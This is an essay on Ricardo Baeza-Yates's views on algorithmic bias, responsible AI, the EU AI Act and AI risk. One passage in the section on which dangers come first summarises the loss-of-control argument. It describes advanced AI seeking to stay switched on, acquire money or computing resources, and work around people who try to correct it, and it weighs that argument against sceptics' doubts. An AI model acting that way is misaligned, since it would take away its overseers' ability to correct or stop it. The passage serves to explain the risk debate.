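Baeza-Yates has used the word "bias" in two ways. The slides for his Vienna lecture, *Bias in the Web* (Baeza-Yates, 2017), define it as a significant deviation from a prior distribution, which may be unknown. He also told the university that "bias is not wrong by definition". The FA\*IR paper, published the same year, uses a definition from Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, under which a computer system is biased only if it discriminates both systematically and unfairly. People's habit of reading the same few popular pages is a bias only in the first sense, and it is useful because servers can keep those pages ready.

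The confusion over what "bias" means extends well beyond him. In *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research*, Jarrahi, Karami and colleagues (2026) used software to sort 6,520 articles by topic and found two broad meanings, one about technical performance and one about social and ethical effects. Some researchers even treat bias as a setting to adjust, for the old reason that a learning program with no preference among possible explanations could not generalise from its examples.

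The statistical definition lets an engineer measure a skew before anyone agrees on whether it is unjust. But it needs a baseline, and people often disagree about which one to use. The 2018 article reports that women are just under 12 per cent of the editors of Wikipedia biographies and 11 per cent of its editors overall, and calls this a "small positive bias". Compared with women's share of the population, the same 12 per cent is a large negative bias.

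Choosing p in FA\*IR raises the same problem. A target share is a political decision, and critics can fairly object that a formula makes it look technical. The authors agree that the algorithm can't make this decision. They expect p to come from a law or a voluntary commitment. They mention a US goal that 12 per cent of federal agency workers should have disabilities, and a Spanish rule that at least 40 per cent of candidates in larger voting districts must be women. They also accept that a fair share may differ from an equal one if qualifications differ for legitimate reasons.

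This is a good answer for p, since a published target is easier to challenge than a preference hidden in a ranking. It is less complete for α, which sets how large a shortfall to tolerate. Few laws that set a quota also set a significance level, so engineers will probably choose α.

An objection that is harder to answer is that fixing the ranking may leave the rest of the cycle unchanged. FA\*IR reorders people after another program has scored them, and doesn't change the scores or the history behind them. Recruiters who see more women might hire more of them, and so produce better data later, but the 2017 tests covered only one round.

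Baeza-Yates told ACM that companies must reduce bias at every stage, even if they lose some revenue. Search Engine Journal, reporting on one of his talks, took him to mean that users must also recognise their own biases, not only expect engineers to tune algorithms. The journal concluded from this that the systems need only do better than people who are unaware of their biases.

### How far newer evidence supports the loop

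*Human-AI Coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2023), which Baeza-Yates co-wrote, is the most useful review of the evidence. It covers research on recommender systems, the programs that suggest products, posts or routes. The review found only a handful of studies that examined the feedback loop itself. Most research looks only at the step from the recommendation to the user's choice.

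Good evidence supports that step. In one experiment, Twitter showed some users a timeline with the newest posts first, and others its personalised timeline. Personalisation substantially increased the reach of political messages, and mainstream right-wing parties gained more from it than left-wing ones. The researchers could attribute the difference to the algorithm because they had a comparison group. But the experiment didn't track what happened when the users' reactions became new training data.

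Simulations do cover the whole feedback loop. In one model of predictive policing, officers go each day to the districts with the highest predicted crime, and the crimes they find there feed into the next prediction. The program keeps sending them back to the same places, until its predictions no longer resemble the historical record. The researchers then made the program less likely to send officers to a district as it took in the crimes they had found there. This suggests that a single repair can sometimes be enough if it acts on the feedback itself. In another model, a recommender that predicted tastes perfectly narrowed users' interests quickly, while some randomness and a larger choice of items slowed the process. These simulations show that such loops are possible, but their results depend on the models' assumptions.

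The evidence also complicates the worry in the article that personalisation shuts each user in a closed world. *Social Physics* (2026) describes a "diversity paradox", in which recommendations make each person's choices more varied but the population's choices less varied overall, because people tend to try the same things. That supports the claim that the popular become more popular, but counts against the idea that everyone ends up in a separate bubble, at least for shopping and music.

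To settle the matter, researchers would need to know what a platform recommended, how people responded, and how the company retrained its system on those responses, over many rounds. Platforms rarely share such data. Pedreschi and colleagues suggested giving outside researchers special access to run experiments. They hoped the EU's Digital Services Act would help, though in 2023 it was unclear how that access would work.

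Baeza-Yates has continued to work on these problems. The dblp bibliography lists a 2025 paper, *Unequal Opportunities*, on bias in the places that language models recommend. KTH's *Publications by Ricardo Alberto Baeza-Yates* also lists a 2025 paper on reducing bias in data and a 2026 paper on credit scoring, *The Illusion of Improvement*, which deals with methods for guessing how rejected applicants would have behaved. Lenders face a version of presentation bias because they find out whether people repay only if they lend to them. According to a daily.dev summary of an interview, he has also warned that AI agents can amplify bias as they act in sequence.

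Other researchers have found several of the links in language models. Khan and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, found that models prefer certain sources, sometimes regardless of content, and still do so when told not to. An agent that searches the web could therefore favour guide A because of the site it appears on. Larger models may not solve this. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested how models treat politicians, countries and companies, and found stronger bias in larger models. Training models to follow instructions reduced the bias only slightly.

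The loop is closest to complete when a language model learns from text that language models wrote. In the controlled tests that Pedreschi and colleagues reviewed, the new text became less varied in both wording and substance. On the open web, people also edit what models write, throw much of it away and add text of their own, so variety could decline more slowly there.

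## His case for responsible AI, and where others disagree

### What he means by responsible AI

Baeza-Yates's views on AI policy start from the observation that people influence every stage of the bias cycle, from the data to the page layout. In *An Introduction to Responsible AI* (2023), he argues that institutions should be accountable for bad uses of AI. He wants systems to benefit individuals, societies and the environment without interfering with human agency, causing harm, discriminating or wasting resources.

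He rejects the two other common names for responsible AI. "Ethical AI" suggests that a machine can make moral judgements, which only people can do. "Trustworthy AI" implies that users should trust something that doesn't work all the time. If a company had sold tickets for "trustworthy aviation" a hundred years ago, he writes, its customers should have worried. He admits that responsibility is a human trait too, but the law already extends it to institutions, so a bank can be responsible for what its loan software does, though the software itself can't.

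The argument against "trustworthy" is weaker than the one against "ethical". People call a bridge trustworthy when there is good evidence that it will stay up, without implying that it has a character. Read literally, "responsible AI" also attaches a human trait to a machine. Who has to show that a system is reliable matters more than the term, and he clearly holds that designers should produce the evidence rather than leave users to take it on trust.

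He also reverses the phrase "human in the loop", which engineers use when a person can check or stop an automated decision. He says humans should be in charge, with computers in the loop. When a bank's software refuses a loan and nobody at the bank has the final say, people tend to blame the software instead of the bank.

### What goes wrong

In *Responsible AI* (2024), Baeza-Yates sorts irresponsible AI into five classes: discrimination, pseudoscientific predictions from people's bodies, human incompetence, wasteful computing, and the harms of generative AI, such as disinformation and damage to mental health. By July 2026 his list had ten entries, including the replacement of workers and the loss of mental skills.

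His example of pseudoscience is software that claims to detect sexual or political orientation from a photograph. According to *Don't Humanize AI!* (Aichinger-Fankhauser, 2023), he told a Vienna audience that such programs merely rediscover stereotypes. A program may respond to glasses, make-up or the angle of a selfie, which reflect a group's habits and don't show that a face reveals orientation.

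In *The Limitations of Data, ML & Us*, Baeza-Yates (2026) returns to COMPAS as an example of incompetence. COMPAS used 137 features to predict reoffending and was right about 65 per cent of the time. A simple statistical model with two features was right about 67 per cent of the time. The difference is within the margin of error, but the other 135 features evidently added very little accuracy.

He also thinks developers pay too much attention to average accuracy. If there are two easy cases for every hard one, a model that is right 83 per cent of the time could be perfect on the easy cases and no better than a coin toss on the hard ones. Some errors also do far more damage than others. He and Mohammadi-Seif trained medical image classifiers with an extra penalty for dangerous mistakes, such as missing a tumour. On four sets of medical images, this cut these mistakes by 20 to 92 per cent compared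 with the best standard methods.

### The nine ACM principles

In October 2022, ACM's American and European technology policy committees issued nine principles for algorithmic systems (ACM, 2022). Baeza-Yates led the drafting with Jeanna Matthews, a computer scientist at Clarkson University. *Statement on Principles for Responsible Algorithmic Systems* (Baeza-Yates and Matthews, 2022) applies the principles to any software that makes or recommends decisions, whether or not it uses AI.

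| Principle | What an organisation should do |
|---|---|
| Legitimacy and competency | Have the authority, expertise and scientific basis for the system before building it |
| Minimizing harm | Assess possible harm routinely, especially discrimination |
| Security and privacy | Guard against malicious parties at every phase |
| Transparency | Document the choice of data and models, and help outsiders test them |
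| Interpretability and explainability | Explain both the general procedure and particular decisions |
| Maintainability | Keep tests and error logs, and retrain or replace models when conditions change |
| Contestability and auditability | Let people challenge results, and keep records that auditors can check |
| Accountability and responsibility | Answer for the system's decisions, even unexplained ones |
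| Limiting environmental impacts | Report carbon emissions and keep them reasonable for the accuracy needed |

Legitimacy comes first because an organisation has to settle it before building anything. The designers need explicit permission to build the system and real knowledge of the field where people will use it. The intended use needs a scientific basis, and the people affected should widely accept it as legitimate. Legal and ethical assessments must confirm that the risks are proportionate to the problem.

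Suppose a company wants to score job applicants' honesty from a video. Under the legitimacy principle, it would not build the program, because nobody has shown that a face reveals honesty. Baeza-Yates and Matthews rule out a very similar case, software that infers personality from facial images. Most remedies for bias, by contrast, start once the program exists, for instance by checking that it gives men and women similar scores. FA\*IR, Baeza-Yates's own ranking method, also takes the scores as given.

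The demand for social acceptance is harder to apply because the authors don't specify whose approval counts or how to measure it. Tax evaders, for example, may object to any program that catches them. The principles are also voluntary. The authors call them "inspirational" and leave liability to the law.

Baeza-Yates has tried to influence the law as well. In 2024 he told Northeastern University that he belonged to the ACM and IEEE policy committees and was an expert for the World Economic Forum and the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments that cooperate on AI policy. He thought regulation was "not going well" but was still needed, because otherwise "a lot of bad things might happen".

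### His objections to the EU AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act sorts AI systems into four classes of risk. It bans a few uses, such as some kinds of social scoring, and sets strict duties for high-risk ones, such as deciding who gets credit. In the limited-risk class, providers mainly have to tell people that they are dealing with AI. Most other systems face no specific duties. Baeza-Yates criticised the draft in 2023, and his slides from July 2026 repeat the criticisms.

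He would rather regulate problems, sector by sector, with rules that apply to any technology. Otherwise, he warned in a talk covered in Complexity Science Hub's *AI*, lawmakers will need new rules for every invention, such as blockchain or quantum computing. Isabelle Hupont, of the European Commission's research centre, defends the Act on nearly the same grounds. She argues in Fundación Bankinter's *Responsible AI* that it will last because it regulates what people use AI for rather than the algorithms, which can be obsolete in months.

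This reply answers only part of his complaint, because Baeza-Yates knows that the Act targets uses and objects that it covers them only when they involve AI. But the high-risk list already consists largely of sectors and problems, including hiring, education and policing, so a sectoral law on hiring would overlap considerably with the Act. Elsewhere, he has been more relaxed about rules for single technologies. He told Martínez and Gutiérrez that Australia's ban on social media for under-16s was an example of clear regulation, and that Chile should study China's 2023 rules on generative AI for ideas worth copying.

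He also objects that risk is continuous, so the boundaries between the classes are arbitrary. He asked why there was a "high" and a "low" but no "medium". He expects a conflict of interest when companies assess their own systems.

Laws often set thresholds on a continuous scale, though. Speed limits are arbitrary near the boundary, but drivers still need to know the limit. The ACM statement he led also recommends "impact tiers", with stricter transparency for systems that affect hiring, housing, credit or human life. His argument that nobody can yet measure the risk is stronger. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and the Commission admitted when it proposed the law that solid evidence of harm was scarce.

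Baeza-Yates prefers the American system for approving medicines, in which a product must pass one stage of study before moving to the next. A hiring program might first score old applications, then run beside recruiters without influencing them, and then handle a few real vacancies. Regulators would learn something about actual harm before the program went on general sale. They would probably still need risk classes, since the same American agency sorts medical devices into three. Staged approval suits a hiring program better than a general language model, which has thousands of uses and which its maker may change every few months.

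His last objection is that the Act doesn't cover software without AI. He cites Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2020 and compared welfare records with averaged tax data. Someone who earned 26,000 dollars in half a year and nothing in the other half would appear to have earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight, including the fortnights when they were rightly claiming benefits. The system issued 470,000 wrong debts. He also cites Horizon, the British Post Office's faulty accounting software, which harmed thousands of families.

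These examples are the strongest part of his case. The Act's preamble excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people, which probably rules out Robodebt's averaging, even though some legal scholars complain that the Act's definition of AI is broad enough to include almost all software. He goes too far, however, when he says that systems without AI are "free of regulation". The EU's data protection law restricts fully automated decisions about people whatever the technology, and he has advised developers to check whether that rule covers their work.

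Some critics who share his doubts about the evidence would keep the Act rather than start again. They would amend sector laws, such as those on medical devices, where these overlap with the Act, and have the Commission revise the list of high-risk uses as evidence comes in.

### The Act in late 2026, and his advice to Chile

The EU has so far changed the AI Act's timetable more than its design. The Council gave the amendments final approval in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the duties for listed high-risk uses will now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, but that the duty to tell people they are dealing with AI took effect on schedule in August 2026. The Act will not apply in full until 2028, according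 to an October 2026 update to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

The amendments also simplify the duties of smaller organisations and tighten the rules on sexual deepfakes, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the amendments more cosmetic than real. She thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, whereas Baeza-Yates wants rules for more software, so a delay satisfies neither of them.

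When Graells-Garrido asked Baeza-Yates in 2025 what he would tell Chile's president, Baeza-Yates first asked that Chile not copy the EU. He said Chile should regulate by area, such as health or education, and cover all software. He also wanted the government to adopt responsible AI first and make the country an example to others. After winning the national prize, he had already warned that Chile's AI bill would copy many mistaken European ideas.

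His plan would close the Robodebt gap, but it needs regulators in every sector who understand software, and a small country may struggle to find them. He doesn't accept that the rules would hold back innovation. He argues that good regulation produces the best innovation and prevents the bad kind.

### Do language models understand anything?

Baeza-Yates advises audiences not to humanise technology. He says language models process and generate data rather than read or write, because they don't understand anything. In his view, they "b.s. convincingly" rather than reason, and what people call hallucinations are mistakes.

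Part of his evidence comes from the kinds of mistakes AI makes. He and Marina Estévez-Almenzar examined a program that sorted pictures of cats and dogs into 37 breeds with 93 per cent accuracy. Of its 241 errors, eight were mistakes no person would make. In other research he cites, changing a single pixel was enough to make a program misread an image. Such failures suggest that these programs learn something different from what people learn, which makes their errors hard to predict. But these programs are image classifiers, which are much simpler than current language models.

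Results in mathematics count against the claim that models don't reason. In July 2025, experimental language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top school pupils, enough for a gold-medal score. The problems were new and each answer had to be a full proof, so answers that only sounded convincing would have earned few marks.

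This is evidence about capability. Baeza-Yates could still hold that a system can prove a theorem without understanding it, if understanding means knowing what words refer to in the world. But on that definition, people can no longer infer what a model can or can't do from its lack of understanding.

### Which dangers come first

In his September 2026 comments on Bill Gates's essay, republished by Grupo de Diarios América, Baeza-Yates called such essays a useful counterweight to big technology companies' exaggerated marketing and to the "dystopian predictions" of some AI scientists, though he didn't specify which predictions. In the abstract of a talk three months earlier, *Ten key questions for developing responsible AI* (Baeza-Yates, 2026), he promised to help companies manage "real—not imagined—risks".

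The best-known dark prediction is that people will lose control of advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of neural networks, took it seriously in 2023. In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, he wrote that there was no guarantee that someone wouldn't soon build dangerous autonomous systems whose behaviour departs from human goals and values.

The usual argument is that developers train a system to pursue a goal, but the training captures only roughly what they wanted. Staying switched on and gaining access to money or computers help with almost any goal, so a system that is good at planning will tend to pursue them. It may then work around the people who try to correct it, and the more capable it is, the more damage it can do before they stop it. Sceptics can reasonably doubt that training produces goals this persistent, or that developers would miss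 the warning signs.

Models' lack of understanding is not a reason to dismiss the argument, because none of its steps requires understanding or malice. Baeza-Yates himself concedes in his slides that models "have no intentions, but they can cause harm". Robodebt caused harm with simple arithmetic.

People can count the present harms of AI. In his July slides, Baeza-Yates cites the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, which has recorded more than 16,000 AI incidents and adds over 600 a month. But past incidents are a poor guide to what more capable systems might do. Under his own legitimacy principle, a company would have to show that the risks were proportionate before building such a system.

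Baeza-Yates and Bengio agree on more than the word "dystopian" suggests. Bengio also expected disinformation, wanted researchers to study both kinds of risk, and feared that competition would make companies less open. Baeza-Yates told Martínez and Gutiérrez that ethics lags behind technology until something goes wrong, and put most of the blame on a financial system that rewards the short term.

### Jobs and inequality

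Among present harms, he is especially worried about the loss of first jobs. He told *El Mercurio* that AI, like earlier technologies, will create jobs as well as destroy them, but that most of those now disappearing are the easiest to get and the ones people take after university. Without that apprenticeship, people can't gain the experience they need to master their work.

His evidence is that youth unemployment has risen in the United States, which could have other causes. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen give him better support in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), because they compared young workers in different occupations. Using American payroll records, they found a 13 per cent relative decline in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI. That measures a possible harm directly, but other changes in the same occupations, such as the end of the pandemic hiring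 boom in technology, could explain part of the decline.

He also argues that AI is making a few people rich while those who suffer from it are generally the poorest. He says half the planet can't use generative AI because they have no internet connection or don't speak a widely used language. Well over half the world is online, so his figure depends on how many of those people the language barrier excludes.

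People who can use chatbots may get answers that reflect someone else's culture. Baeza-Yates says a chatbot asked how many continents there are will answer seven, because Americans count North and South America separately. Many Latin Americans learn at school that America is one continent. He calls this cultural colonisation and expects it to matter more on subjects where the difference is harder to notice.

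Baeza-Yates doubts that AI will change course without coordinated global action, and agrees with Gates that none exists. Gates would start with the countries that host the main developers and control critical parts of the supply chain. That is probably the quickest way to get common rules, but it would leave most of the people Baeza-Yates is worried about unrepresented at the first meetings.
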